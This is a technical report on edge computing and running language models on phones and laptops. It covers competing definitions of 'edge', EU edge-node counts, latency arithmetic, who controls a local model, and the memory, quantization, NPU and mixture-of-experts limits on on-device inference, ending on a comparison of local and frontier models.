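# Edge computing and on-device AI: what "edge" means and who controls a model that runs locally

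## What "edge" means and how the word came to cover phones and laptops

Edge computing means processing data near where people or machines produce or use it, instead of in a distant data centre. The term first meant servers that a company placed close to its users, for instance beside a mobile mast or in a rented room in the users' city. Companies now also apply it to artificial intelligence that runs on a person's phone or laptop, with no server involved. The two arrangements differ in who is in control. A server near the user still belongs to a company, which can read what arrives and decide what runs there. A model on a laptop may be controlled by the laptop's owner alone or largely by the firm that makes the operating system, and the term "edge" is used in either case.

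In this report, a model is a large set of numbers together with a recipe for calculating with them. Training adjusts the numbers until the outputs are useful. The finished numbers are called weights and are stored in an ordinary file. Inference is using a trained model to produce an output. A language model handles text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and generates an answer one token at a time. The prompt is the text a person gives it. Most people use hosted models, which run on the servers of a company (the provider) that can see, limit or end their use. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run, whether or not the developer has published the training data and code. On-device inference is inference on the user's own phone, computer or other device. The network edge consists of servers located near users and owned by telecom, content-delivery or cloud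 companies.

### From web caches to cloudlets and fog

*The Emergence of Edge Computing* (Satyanarayanan, 2017) traces the idea, which is older than the name, to the late 1990s, when Akamai introduced content delivery networks to speed up the web. These networks keep copies of popular pages and videos on machines in many places, so a reader in Madrid can fetch a page from Madrid instead of California. The machines did little computing beyond small tasks such as inserting a local advertisement.

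A separate line of research began because portable devices had little computing power. In 1997 Brian Noble and colleagues got speech recognition to work acceptably on one by sending the heavy computation to a nearby server, and two years later Satyanarayanan and Jason Flinn used the same approach to save battery. After cloud computing arrived in the mid-2000s, the cloud became the obvious place to send this kind of work, and Apple's Siri and Google's speech recognition both used it. But the distance to the data centres caused delays. Satyanarayanan cites measurements by Ang Li and colleagues, who timed the round trip from 260 places around the world to the best Amazon data centre for each. The average was 74 milliseconds, and the wireless link between the phone and the network adds to that.

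In 2009 Satyanarayanan and three co-authors proposed adding a layer of "cloudlets" between the user's device and the cloud. These are small data centres close to the user that can run any program, as the cloud can, but hold only cached copies of what the cloud stores. In a later experiment, a phone in Pittsburgh sent pictures over Wi-Fi either to a cloudlet or to one of several Amazon data centres, where software recognized the buildings in each picture and sent back labels. Responses took longer from more distant sites. The phone also used more energy while it waited, 1.1 joules per picture with the cloudlet against 3.1 with Amazon's eastern US site and 5.1 with the western one. Processing the pictures on the phone avoided the network but was still slower than using the cloudlet. In this research, the edge was the nearby machine that helped the weaker phone.

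Flavio Bonomi and colleagues introduced the term "fog computing" in 2012. They wanted several layers of machines between the cloud and the sensors of the "internet of things" (networked devices such as meters, cameras and factory equipment), and were concerned more with the number of sensors than with the speed of any one response. Telecom companies were also interested, since they already owned buildings and masts close to users. Nokia and IBM released a computing platform for 4G networks in 2013, and a year later the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) started work on a standard for "mobile edge computing". According to the Linux Foundation's *Open Glossary of Edge Computing* (2020), ETSI changed "mobile" to "multi-access" in 2016 to include non-cellular networks. The glossary also describes the term "fog" as having fallen into disuse.

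The telecom sense of "edge" is still in use. W.Media's *Europe launches EURO-3C, a pan-continental digital infrastructure project* (2026) describes a €75 million scheme, led by the Spanish operator Telefónica, with more than 70 edge and cloud nodes, none of them phones, in 13 countries.

### Four definitions side by side

People in the industry have complained about the word "edge" for years. The Linux Foundation's *Edge Computing Just Got Its Rosetta Stone* (2018), which announced the glossary, opens with a few competing one-line definitions, including "anything that's not cloud" and "the bumper of a car". Matt Trifiro, a publisher of the industry report *State of the Edge*, says in Linux Magazine's *The View from the Edge* that most definitions serve the interest of the vendor or pundit who wrote them. ETNO, the European association of telecom operators, acknowledged in 2023 that "edge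 cloud" had no commonly agreed definition.

More careful authors also disagree. *Edge Computing* (Shi, Cao and colleagues, 2016) defines the term for academic researchers, and *Fog Computing Conceptual Model* (Iorga, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) defines it for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Internet of Things (IoT) Edge Challenges and Functions* (Hong, Hong and colleagues), which engineers know as RFC 9556, gives the consensus of a research group within the Internet Research Task Force. The table compares these definitions with the one in the Linux Foundation's glossary.

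| Source | Where the edge is | Does a phone count? |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Anything that computes or carries data on the way from a data source to the cloud | Yes, when it sits between a body sensor and the cloud |
| Iorga and colleagues | The outermost layer: end devices and their users. Machines between that layer and the cloud are "fog" | Yes |
| Linux Foundation | Both sides of the "last mile", the link between a customer and a network company | Yes, as part of the "device edge" or "user edge" |
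| Hong and colleagues | Machines between end devices and cloud data centres | No, although it may do computing of its own |

The second and fourth rows contradict each other. Hong and colleagues call a server at the foot of a mobile mast an edge device and a phone an end device. Iorga and colleagues call the server a fog node and the phone the edge. The disagreement is partly about labels, because Hong and colleagues accept that end devices can host computation, alone or as part of a larger edge system.

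Shi and colleagues define the edge relative to where the data starts. A phone is the edge for data from a heart-rate sensor, while a small data centre further along the network is the edge for data from the phone. This leaves unclear whether a phone counts as the edge when it answers a question its owner has typed into it, but one of their examples suggests that it does. They imagine a search for a lost child in which each phone searches its own camera footage and reports only the result. They count this as edge computing, and it is close to what people now mean by AI "at the edge".

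The Linux Foundation's split at the last mile is the most useful here, because the network company's property ends roughly there. The service provider edge, which the glossary formerly called the infrastructure edge, is on the network company's side, and the user edge is on the user's side. The user edge includes phones and PCs, but also the server room of an office or a factory.

Some definitions of edge computing also involve control over the software. Hong and colleagues distinguish edge computing from ordinary local computing by its use of the cloud's management and orchestration tools, which let somebody install, update and coordinate software on many machines from afar. The Linux Foundation's glossary similarly describes software that takes no account of central cloud resources or remote management as closer to a traditional on-premises program than to an "edge-native" application.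 Taken literally, these definitions would make a model that a browser company installs and updates on millions of laptops a good example of edge computing, while a model that someone downloads and runs with the Wi-Fi off would hardly count.

### The word moves onto the device

Companies have ignored that distinction when naming products. Google AI Edge, introduced with the words "Run AI on-device", is a set of developer tools for running models on Android phones, iPhones and embedded devices and in web pages. Its runtime for language models (the software that loads the weights and does the calculations) is LiteRT-LM, which handles Google's own Gemma models as well as other companies' models, including Llama, Phi-4 and Qwen. A demonstration app, AI Edge Gallery, runs models entirely offline and became available on Apple's Macs in June 2026 (Pandey, 2026, *Google’s new Mac app keeps your AI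 chats off the internet*). The founding statement of llama.cpp, a program for running downloaded models on ordinary computers, also refers to the edge.

Google's usage is not entirely consistent. In a May 2026 post, Google recommends LiteRT-LM for "mobile and edge environments", which suggests that phones are separate from the edge. But in the brand as a whole, "edge" means the user's device, the sense that Hong and colleagues exclude.

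On-device AI can give users varying freedom to choose a model. According to TechTarget, users of the Gallery app can browse and download hundreds of open models from Hugging Face, a website that hosts model files. A developer can use the same Google tools to build a single model into an app and give users no choice of model. In a third arrangement, the maker of a device, operating system or browser preinstalls and maintains the model. All three are on-device inference, and the prompt may stay on the phone in all three.

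### What the European Union counts

The European Union has a target of 10,000 edge nodes by 2030, so it had to define "edge node" in law. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/1353* (2023) counts compute nodes that provide latency (delay) below 20 milliseconds. Such a node is a server or a connected set of computing resources operated as part of an edge computing infrastructure, typically in an edge data centre at the infrastructure edge. Apart from the 20-millisecond limit, this is nearly word for word the "Edge Node" entry in the Linux Foundation's glossary. To count toward the target, a node must also aim for a net-zero carbon impact and have physical and cyber security.

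Phones and laptops have almost no network delay, but they add nothing to the total because they aren't part of edge computing infrastructure in this sense. The European Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026) estimates that the Union had 7,451 qualifying nodes at the end of 2025. Of these, 89% were on companies' own premises, each taking up about half a rack. The Linux Foundation's scheme places a server in a company's own building at the user edge, so most of the nodes the EU counts are on the opposite side of the last mile from the "typical" node in the law. National data centres made up 6% of the nodes but up to 92% of the computing capacity, which suggests that the number of nodes is a poor guide to how much computing happens near users.

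The 20-millisecond limit is also less strict than it seems. According to the same report, the round trip from Poland to Frankfurt takes roughly 10 to 15 milliseconds. Judged on delay alone, a large, conventional data centre in Frankfurt could therefore count as the "edge" for a Warsaw business with a fast connection.

The European Commission expects to reach 10,000 nodes in 2028. Its older figures were much lower, at 498 nodes in 2022 and about 1,836 in 2024. The Commission changed its method in 2025 and warns that the new figures aren't comparable with the old, so the jump to 7,451 doesn't measure growth. The new method uses a telephone survey of a little over 430 IT decision-makers, a public directory of data centres and, for companies' own premises, an extrapolation from statistics on firms with 250 or more employees.

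### One request in four places

Suppose someone pastes a hospital letter into an app and asks for a summary in plain words. The model that writes the summary could be in any of four places.

The model could run on the phone, which belongs to the person who asked or perhaps to an employer. No outside company then needs to receive the letter. However, the app and the operating system both handle the text, so the letter stays private only as long as neither sends a copy elsewhere.

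The model could run on a server at a cell site. According to the Linux Foundation's glossary, these servers are within about 15 kilometres of the radio equipment and have delays ranging from under 1 millisecond to 30 milliseconds. The mobile operator may own the server or rent space to a tenant who owns it. Encryption protects a letter in transit to the model, but an ordinary server has to work on readable text, so whoever runs the model there can read the letter. An operator that only passes along an encrypted request can see its destination and size, but not its contents.

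A third possibility is a content-delivery company's site, where AI at the network edge has become a real business. Cloudflare, which runs one of the large delivery networks, sells a service called Workers AI. Cloudflare's *The AI Inference platform* lists more than 50 models "running close to users in 200+ cities", including open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 4 Scout and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. Cloudflare doesn't train its own language models, but it decides which models go into the catalogue. The app's developer picks one of these or deploys a custom model. The person with the hospital letter can choose a model only if the developer has built in a menu.

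The letter leaves the phone and goes to Cloudflare. For standard requests, Cloudflare commits to keeping inputs and outputs no longer than it needs to deliver the response, with limited exceptions, and to not training models on them. These commitments are substantial, and a customer might reasonably prefer them to another hosted service's terms, but they still concern text that Cloudflare receives and processes. Cloudflare also makes them to its customer, the developer, who may have a quite different policy on keeping what users type. If the developer uses a related Cloudflare product to forward prompts to another AI company, the other company's terms apply instead.

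The last place is a regional data centre, which the Linux Foundation's glossary describes as suited to work that can tolerate delays of 30 to 100 milliseconds. The building often belongs to a specialist landlord such as Equinix or Digital Realty, and cloud companies, content delivery networks and other businesses put their own servers in it. The landlord controls physical access and power, but the company that runs the model can read the letter, as it could at the cell site or in a data centre on another continent.

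As the model moves inward from the mast to the regional centre, the delay grows and the owners change, but the user's position hardly changes, because companies still hold the text and choose the model. The main divide is between the phone and the other three locations. A user can take control of a model that runs on the phone, but the Google tools show that running it there doesn't guarantee control.

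### How much time nearness saves

Sellers of edge computing usually put speed first. How much speed there is to gain follows from a short calculation. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres per second in a vacuum and about a third slower in glass fibre, which comes to 200 kilometres per millisecond. A request has to go out and the response has to come back, so for a server at distance *d* the least possible delay is

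round trip = 2 × *d* ÷ (200 km per millisecond).

A server 1,000 kilometres away therefore adds 10 milliseconds, five in each direction, while one 15 kilometres away adds 0.15. Real networks are slower because cables take detours and every router adds a small delay. Warsaw is about 900 kilometres from Frankfurt in a straight line, which gives 9 milliseconds, and the Commission's figure for the route from Poland was 10 to 15.

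If a server generates 50 tokens per second, a 500-token chatbot answer takes 10 seconds. Moving that server from 1,000 kilometres away to somewhere nearby saves 10 milliseconds, or 0.1 percent. The server streams tokens as it produces them, so the delay from distance doesn't add up across all 500. Opening a secure connection takes a few extra round trips, but at the 74-millisecond average that Li and colleagues measured, the total is still well under half a second. Increasing the distant server's speed to 55 tokens per second would save about 0.9 seconds, some ninety times as much as moving it. For chat, the speed of the hardware therefore matters far more than its location. Running the model on a phone removes the network delay, but the phone may lose more time than it saves if it generates tokens more slowly than a server, and its limited memory restricts it to smaller models.

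Other tasks have much tighter time limits. Shi and colleagues cite a face-recognition system whose response time fell from 900 to 169 milliseconds when its builders moved the computing from the cloud to the edge. Recognizing a face is quick and the answer is short, so the time data spends travelling to and from the cloud makes up a large part of the wait. Virtual-reality headsets have an even stricter limit, which Satyanarayanan puts at 16 milliseconds between a turn of the head and the matching change in the picture; beyond that, the scene stops looking stable. Sending data to and from a server 1,000 kilometres away would use up 10 of those 16 milliseconds, not counting the time needed to draw the picture.

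Video also produces a lot of data. Satyanarayanan calculates that 12,000 people sending high-definition video from their phones would fill a 100-gigabit-per-second link, and that a million would need 8.5 terabits per second. If a nearby machine analyses the video and forwards only its findings, such as a list of recognized objects, traffic to the cloud falls by a factor of between a thousand and a million. A typed question is only a few hundred bytes, so processing it nearby would save very little traffic.

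Speech tolerates less delay than chat but more than virtual reality. By Satyanarayanan's figures, people take 300 to 450 milliseconds to recognize a short spoken phrase, so a detour of 74 milliseconds is a noticeable share of a natural pause in conversation. A voice assistant may also have to turn sound into text, produce a reply and turn that back into sound, and if those steps happen on different servers, each handover adds another trip. In a Cloudflare brochure (2025), the chief technology officer of Deepgram, a maker of voice models, gives low delay as the reason for running its models on Workers AI. This is a customer's testimonial in sales material, but the figures above support it.

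Machine control is the extreme case. Hong and colleagues mention industrial robots and motion-control systems whose control cycles are measured in microseconds. Light travels two kilometres through fibre in ten microseconds, so a controller on a ten-microsecond cycle would have to be within one kilometre of the robot to allow for the round trip, even if its calculations took no time. Consistent timing matters as much as speed, because an occasional late command can wreck a machine, and the public internet doesn't guarantee when a message will arrive. The Linux Foundation's glossary therefore places braking a car or firing an airbag on the user's side of the last mile, however good the connection.

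### Six questions about control

Running a language model close to the user saves little time in a text conversation, so the case for running one on the user's own device has to rest mostly on privacy, cost, offline use, and control. Control is the hardest of these to judge from a product's description, because several parties can each hold part of it. It consists of six powers, each of which can be framed as a question about a particular model on a particular machine.

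1. Who chooses the model? This is the power to decide which model runs when the user makes a request.
2. Who can change it? This is the power to alter the weights or put another version in their place, including through an automatic update.
3. Who sees the prompts and outputs? This is the ability to read what the user gave the model and what it produced, whether at the time or later from a stored record.
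4. Who filters? This is the power to check what goes into or comes out of the model and to block or alter it, often with a guardrail, a filter or separate model that does the checking.
5. Who can stop its use? This is the power to cut a person off from the model, or to keep a copy that they already have from running.
6. Who sets the terms on which hardware and software will run it? This is the power of a company or a government to decide which models and programs a chip, an operating system, a browser or an app store will accept, and under what conditions.

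## How a language model runs on a phone or laptop

Whether a model can fit on a phone or laptop and run at a bearable speed depends mostly on memory. The model's weights are stored as a file in flash storage, the long-term storage that also holds photos and apps. When a person opens an app that uses the model, the runtime copies the weights into working memory, which is smaller but much faster. The processor then reads nearly all of the weights from working memory for every token it generates.

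### One token at a time

The runtime looks up a list of numbers for the latest token, often a few thousand long, which becomes the model's current state. The state passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step compares the state with stored notes on all the earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step multiplies it by large grids of weights. After the last layer, one more multiplication gives a score to every token in the model's vocabulary. The runtime turns the scores into probabilities and picks either the most likely token or a weighted random one. It adds notes on the new token to the store, called the key-value cache, and repeats the cycle. In *LM-METER*, Wang, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran this cycle on a Google Pixel 8 Pro with very small models of half a billion parameters (a parameter is effectively one weight). The phone generated 17 to 23 tokens per second.

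Each weight is used in only two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. A model with 3 billion parameters therefore needs about 6 billion operations per token, which is little work for a modern chip. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) puts an ordinary computer processor at about a trillion operations per second, but the same processor can read only about 50 gigabytes per second from memory. At 4 bits each, the 3 billion weights take up 1.5 gigabytes, so for each token the processor needs about 6 milliseconds to do the arithmetic and 30 milliseconds to read the weights.

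To run at full speed, this processor would need to perform 20 operations for every byte it reads, but generating one token at 4 bits per weight requires only 4 per byte. *RooflineBench* (2026) derives a figure of about 1 at 16 bits per weight. Doubling the chip's memory speed might therefore nearly double the rate at which it generates text, while doubling its arithmetic speed would not increase that rate. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that memory is also the main constraint in data centres.

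### Two formulas for memory and speed

The space a model needs follows from its size and the precision of its weights:

memory for weights in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8.

Three billion parameters at 16 bits take 3 × 16 ÷ 8 = 6 gigabytes. At 4 bits they take 1.5. Since the processor reads those bytes once per token, the memory also sets a ceiling on speed:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

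Bandwidth here is the amount of data memory can deliver per second. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (Cai, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured 57 to 60 gigabytes per second on a Xiaomi 15, a high-end phone from 2024. At 60, the 1.5-gigabyte model can't exceed 40 tokens per second. Apple's M4 Max, a chip for expensive laptops and desktops, reaches 546 gigabytes per second, according to *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025). *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) gives 936 for Nvidia's RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card from 2020. The table applies the formula to these devices and the ordinary processor above, with all weights at 4 bits.

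| Device | Bandwidth (GB/s) | 3 billion parameters (1.5 GB) | 8 billion (4 GB) | 32 billion (16 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PC processor | 50 | 33 tokens/s | 13 | 3 |
| Xiaomi 15 phone | 60 | 40 | 15 | Does not fit |
| Apple M4 Max | 546 | 364 | 137 | 34 |
| RTX 3090 graphics card | 936 | 624 | 234 | 59 |

A good phone runs the model about as fast as an ordinary PC does on its main processor. The M4 Max is about nine times faster than the phone and can hold much larger models.

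Real devices fall short of these upper limits. With Llama 3.2, a model of about 3 billion parameters, Cai and colleagues got 27 tokens per second on the Xiaomi 15 and about 30 on two phones from 2025, which is still faster than most people read. A 7-billion-parameter model ran at about 13 tokens per second. Each test started with a cool battery, in airplane mode and with the screen off, so a warm phone in daily use will probably be slower.

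The shortfall grows on faster chips. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) ran a 7-billion-parameter model on four Nvidia data-centre chips, one user at a time. The chip with the slowest memory (300 gigabytes per second) reached 81% of the speed its memory bandwidth allows, while the one with the fastest (3,350 gigabytes per second) reached only 27%. Generating a token takes hundreds of small calculations, and the main processor has to launch each one. These launches add little to the total time when reading the weights takes 50 milliseconds, but a lot when it takes 4.

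### What a long conversation adds

The key-value cache also occupies memory, and the processor reads it for every token as well. Its size at the usual 16-bit precision is

cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens so far × 2.

The first 2 is for the two lists the model keeps per token, a "key" for finding the token again and a "value" with its content. The last 2 is the number of bytes in 16 bits. A "head" is one of several attention calculations that a layer does in parallel. Mistral 7B has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head, so it needs 128 kilobytes for each token in the conversation. Qwen 2.5 7B, a model of similar size, needs only 56 kilobytes because it has fewer layers and half as many key-value heads.

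Mistral's weights take about 3.6 gigabytes at 4 bits, which limits the phone to just under 17 tokens per second. After 8,192 tokens of conversation (a long report, say), the cache adds 1.07 gigabytes and the limit falls below 13. After 32,768 tokens, the cache takes 4.3 gigabytes, more than the model's weights, and the limit is under 8. An app that seems quick at first can therefore slow down or run out of memory as the conversation grows. Developers respond by shrinking the cache. Apple (2025), for example, describes an on-device model that shares cache entries between its parts.

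### Fewer bits per weight

Quantization is the main reason that useful models fit on phones. Developers usually train models with 16 or more bits per weight, and quantization rounds those weights to a much coarser scale. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into small groups, often of 32 or 64, and stores the range of each group separately. If the weights in one group run from −0.8 to 0.7, the 16 evenly spaced values are 0.1 apart, and a weight of 0.43 becomes 0.4. With 2 bits, the only values are −0.8, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.7, so the same weight becomes 0.2.

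One extreme weight can make rounding less accurate for its whole group. If the largest weight were 7 instead of 0.7, the 4-bit steps would grow to about 0.5, and most of the other weights would lose nearly all their detail. Methods such as GPTQ limit the damage by rounding some weights first, then adjusting the rest to compensate for the error.

Anyone with a downloaded model can quantize it this way. Quantization-aware training gives better results at low precision, but it requires further training, usually by the developer. This training simulates the rounding so that the model learns weights that still work after they are rounded. Apple used this method to reduce its 2025 model, which has about 3 billion parameters, to 2 bits per weight, or roughly 0.75 gigabytes in total. Google has also released quantization-aware versions of its Gemma 4 models (Bonggolto, 2026, *Google's latest Pixel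 AI push keeps your data on your phone*).

How much accuracy a model loses to rounding depends on the model, the method and what gets rounded. Saad-Falcon and colleagues advise running a larger model at 4 bits rather than a smaller one at higher precision, which suggests that the loss at 4 bits is usually smaller than the loss from choosing a smaller model. But they measure accuracy per watt, so this doesn't show that a 4-bit model is as good as the original.

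Rounding activations, the model's intermediate results, is riskier than rounding weights. Cai and colleagues tried it on phones with Qualcomm's software, which stores activations as 16-bit integers with one fixed range for a whole block of numbers. Speed more than doubled, but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of real text, rose by 4.7% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama and by 20.7% for the 1-billion-parameter version. Even at 16 bits, a single fixed range for over 200,000 numbers has the same problem with extreme values as the group of weights above.

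A smaller file also doesn't guarantee that a model will run faster by the same factor. On Chen's slowest chip, a 7-billion-parameter model took 62 milliseconds per token at 16 bits. Three programs that stored the weights at 4 bits took 59, 45 and 17 milliseconds. Only the last came close to the fourfold speedup expected from the formula. All three saved memory, but the first two lost most of that speedup because their calculations suited the chip poorly.

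### What a neural processing unit adds

Recent phones and laptops contain a neural processing unit (NPU), a circuit built to multiply large grids of low-precision numbers. In tests by Cai and colleagues, the NPU in the Xiaomi 15 reached 16 trillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with about 2.5 trillion for the phone's graphics processor. Most of this capacity does not help a language model write faster, because memory limits its writing speed.

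When a model reads the prompt, it already has all the tokens, so it can process them together and use each weight many times after fetching it once. Arithmetic then limits the speed, and the NPU does well. On a OnePlus 15 running a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the NPU processed 1,464 prompt tokens per second and the main processor 300. But when writing the answer, the NPU generated only 23 tokens per second and the main processor 56.

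If the hospital letter from the previous section has 1,000 tokens and its summary has 200, then at these rates the main processor alone would need about 6.9 seconds and the NPU alone 9.4. If the NPU processed the letter and the main processor generated the summary, the job would take 4.3 seconds, not counting the handover.

The NPU generates text slowly partly because its ordinary path to memory carries only about 40 gigabytes per second. It also has to wait for instructions from the main processor. Each token involves some 533 separate operations, and a message to the NPU and back takes 20 to 30 microseconds, so the messages alone can add 11 to 16 milliseconds per token. The NPU used about a third as much energy per token as the main processor when reading the prompt, but more than three times as much when generating text. These measurements all come from phones with Qualcomm chips, and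 Apple's or Google's NPUs may behave differently. Google has built a version of its small Gemma 4 E2B model specifically for the AI chip in its Pixel phones.

NPUs also affect who controls a local model. On the OnePlus 15, llama.cpp's open-source NPU code processed prompts at only 115 tokens per second, less than a tenth of the speed of Qualcomm's software. It used the NPU's vector unit but not the much more powerful matrix unit. Qualcomm's faster code is closed-source. A user can still run any model that fits on the main processor, but getting the full benefit of the NPU means relying on the chip maker's software and the calculations it supports.

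### More weights than each token needs

The models described so far use every weight for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer's feed-forward part consists of many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 40 layers with 256 experts each, and the router picks eight per layer, so the model uses only about 3 billion of its roughly 35 billion parameters per token.

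Memory depends on all 35 billion parameters, which should take 17.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. The actual file is 20.4 gigabytes because it also stores the ranges for each group and keeps some parts at higher precision. Speed depends on only the 3 billion active parameters, or about 1.5 gigabytes read per token. On an M4 Max, the maximum speed is therefore around 364 tokens per second, compared with 31 for a model of the same total size that used every weight. This design suits a laptop with plenty of memory. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, one of the models that Cloudflare serves from its network, is also a mixture of experts, and it fits into the 128 gigabytes of a well-equipped M4 Max.

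A phone has the opposite problem. It could read 1.5 gigabytes per token easily enough, but it has nowhere to put the other 19. Phones have roughly 10 gigabytes of working memory, by the estimate of Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lever*, and the operating system and other apps take their share. Flash storage has room, but it delivers only about 5 gigabytes per second, a twelfth of the phone's memory bandwidth. *LazyWeights* (2026) adds a second term to the speed formula for this case:

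time per token = bytes from memory ÷ memory bandwidth + bytes from flash ÷ flash bandwidth.

Loading weights can take up most of the time when a phone runs a model from flash storage. Wang, Li and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters this way on a OnePlus 12, and each token took 1.08 seconds, 91% of which was spent loading weights.

A mixture of experts should do better, since the phone has to load only the experts chosen for each token. Shams (2026), in *Paging the Experts*, tested this by running the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on an iPhone 17 Pro Max. Each token uses 320 experts (eight in each of 40 layers), or about 570 megabytes if none of them is already in memory. Loading at 5 gigabytes per second would allow nearly 9 tokens per second. The phone generated about 2 to 3, and answers of 512 tokens took around five minutes.

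Keeping recently used experts in memory had limited benefit. A 512-megabyte cache had room for 303 experts and followed the common rule of discarding the least recently used first. It met none of the requests, because the 320 requests for each token pushed out every expert before the next token could reuse it. A 576-megabyte cache had room for 341 experts and met 39% of requests. A model twice the size of a phone's memory can therefore run on the phone, but so slowly that few people would want to chat with it.

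### Guessing ahead

Speculative decoding can reduce the delay from reading the weights by getting more than one token out of each pass through them. A small draft model quickly generates the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in a single pass. If the draft model generates five tokens and the large model accepts the first three, the large model supplies the fourth. The phone has then read the large model's weights once for four tokens instead of four times. The final text follows the large model's own probabilities, so a poor draft model slows generation but doesn't lower the quality of the text.

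Wang, Li and colleagues keep the draft model in working memory and the large one in flash. Their system proposes a branching tree of possible continuations and drops the unpromising ones partway through the large model's check. On average it was 2.9 times faster than simply running the large model from flash, and 1.5 times faster than standard speculative decoding. A 2.9-fold speedup would cut the 8-billion-parameter Llama's 1.08 seconds per token to about 0.4, which is still slow. Proposing more tokens at a time doesn't solve this, because a phone has much less spare computing capacity than a server. Doubling the tree from 16 candidate tokens to 32 raised the checking time from 828 to 1,255 milliseconds.

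### Apple's way past the memory limit

AFM 3 Core Advanced is the larger of the two on-device models in Apple's 2026 generation. Apple stores all 20 billion of its parameters in flash and activates between 1 and 4 billion at a time, depending on the task. A small part of the model uses the prompt to select a set of experts, which the device loads into working memory and combines with a large group of shared experts that are always active. Together they form an ordinary small model that generates the answer. During a long answer, the model repeats this selection from time to time.

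The benefit comes from choosing experts per prompt instead of per token. Apple's announcement doesn't give the number of bits per weight, so this calculation assumes 4. The full model then takes 10 gigabytes, and 4 billion active parameters take 2. At a flash speed of 5 gigabytes per second, loading those 2 gigabytes takes 0.4 seconds. If every token needed a new set of experts, loading alone would take 80 seconds for a 200-token answer. If one set serves the whole answer, the phone loads it once in 0.4 seconds, then writes from memory at up to 30 tokens per second and finishes in about 7 seconds. The 80 seconds is a worst case, since successive tokens often share some experts, and Apple's shared experts reduce the loading further. But Shams's results on the iPhone suggest that per-token choice is still very slow even with some reuse.

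The idea comes from a method that Apple researchers published earlier in *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2025). A small model of 302 million parameters reads the prompt and scores every row and column in the main model's feed-forward grids, and the main model runs with only the highest-scoring ones. The researchers train both models together, so the small one learns which weights matter for which kind of request. When they cut a 9-billion-parameter model to 3 billion this way, it beat an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model trained on more text by 8 points on coding and 5 on mathematics, and came close to the full 9-billion-parameter model. Choosing and loading the weights added less than a tenth of a second per request.

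Weights chosen to suit the prompt can be a poor fit if the conversation changes direction. In the experiments of Hou and colleagues, the selection depended only on the first message, so someone who starts with a recipe and then asks for help with a spreadsheet would be working with weights picked for cooking. Apple's periodic reselection presumably addresses this, but it requires more loading. Going from 20 billion parameters to as few as 1 billion is also a much larger cut than going from 9 billion to 3 billion, and the published results for the smaller cut don't show how much quality would remain after the larger one. According to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, the model runs on Macs and on the iPhone 17 Pro, Pro Max and Air, so it isn't available on older iPhones.

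### Many users, one reading of the weights

A data centre, unlike one person's device, can collect requests from many people and generate the next token for all of them at the same time, which engineers call batching. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for everyone in the batch. With an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, a laptop reads 4 gigabytes to produce one token, while a server with 64 users reads the same 4 gigabytes to produce 64 tokens, or about 63 megabytes per token. Batching also uses arithmetic units that would be idle with a single user.

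Reading a prompt and checking a draft batch tokens in a similar way on a small scale, but someone chatting on a laptop rarely has 64 questions to run at once. Batching also has limits, because the server has to hold and read a separate key-value cache for each user, even though all the users share the weights. For 64 people who are each 8,192 tokens into a conversation with Mistral 7B, the caches total nearly 69 gigabytes, many times the size of the model.

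Batching still saves a lot of energy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that a data-centre chip got 11 to 20 times more correct answers per joule when it processed requests in batches of 64 than when it processed them one at a time. Even without batching, Nvidia's B200 got 1.6 to 2.3 times as many per joule as the M4 Max when both ran the same models. Multiplying the two gives a busy data centre a rough advantage of 18 to 46 times. The measurements cover only the AI processors, so this estimate leaves out cooling and the rest of the building. Hardware may also cost less per answer in a data centre, because an expensive chip can serve 64 people at once while a laptop chip serves one.

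Local models can still save energy if they are much smaller than the hosted model they replace. The same study simulated a day with 80 million requests. Compared with sending every request to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model in batches of 16, sending the easier ones to small models on M4 Max computers cut total energy by 64% and cost by 59%, even though the system misclassified one request in five. The saving comes from using smaller models rather than from running them on laptops, and a data centre that served the same models in batches would probably use even less energy.

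Each answer uses little of the phone's energy. The 3-billion-parameter Llama used about 0.2 joules per token on the OnePlus 15's main processor, so a 500-token answer takes around 100 joules. A 20-watt-hour battery could supply about 700 such answers if it powered nothing else. An app developer who moves a feature from a hosted model to the user's device no longer pays for each request. The user's battery supplies the energy instead, and the user has to pay for a phone with enough memory.

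## How much local models can do and what stays in data centres

A model small enough for a good home computer can now handle most everyday questions. On standard tests, the best such models have trailed the strongest hosted ones by about six months to a year. There is less evidence on long, multi-step work, and it is less favourable to local models. These limits affect control because people can stop relying on hosted models only for tasks that their own machines can do.

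### What fits on a gaming card

In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, compared the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming graphics card with the best models of any kind. The card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost under $2,500 at the time and has 32 gigabytes of memory. It can hold about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits each, with room left for 8,000 tokens of conversation and some overhead. Epoch AI fitted one trend line to the scores of these smaller models and another to those of the strongest models at each date (the frontier), then measured the average time gap between the two lines.

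| Test | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combined score that includes the next two tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | People's votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

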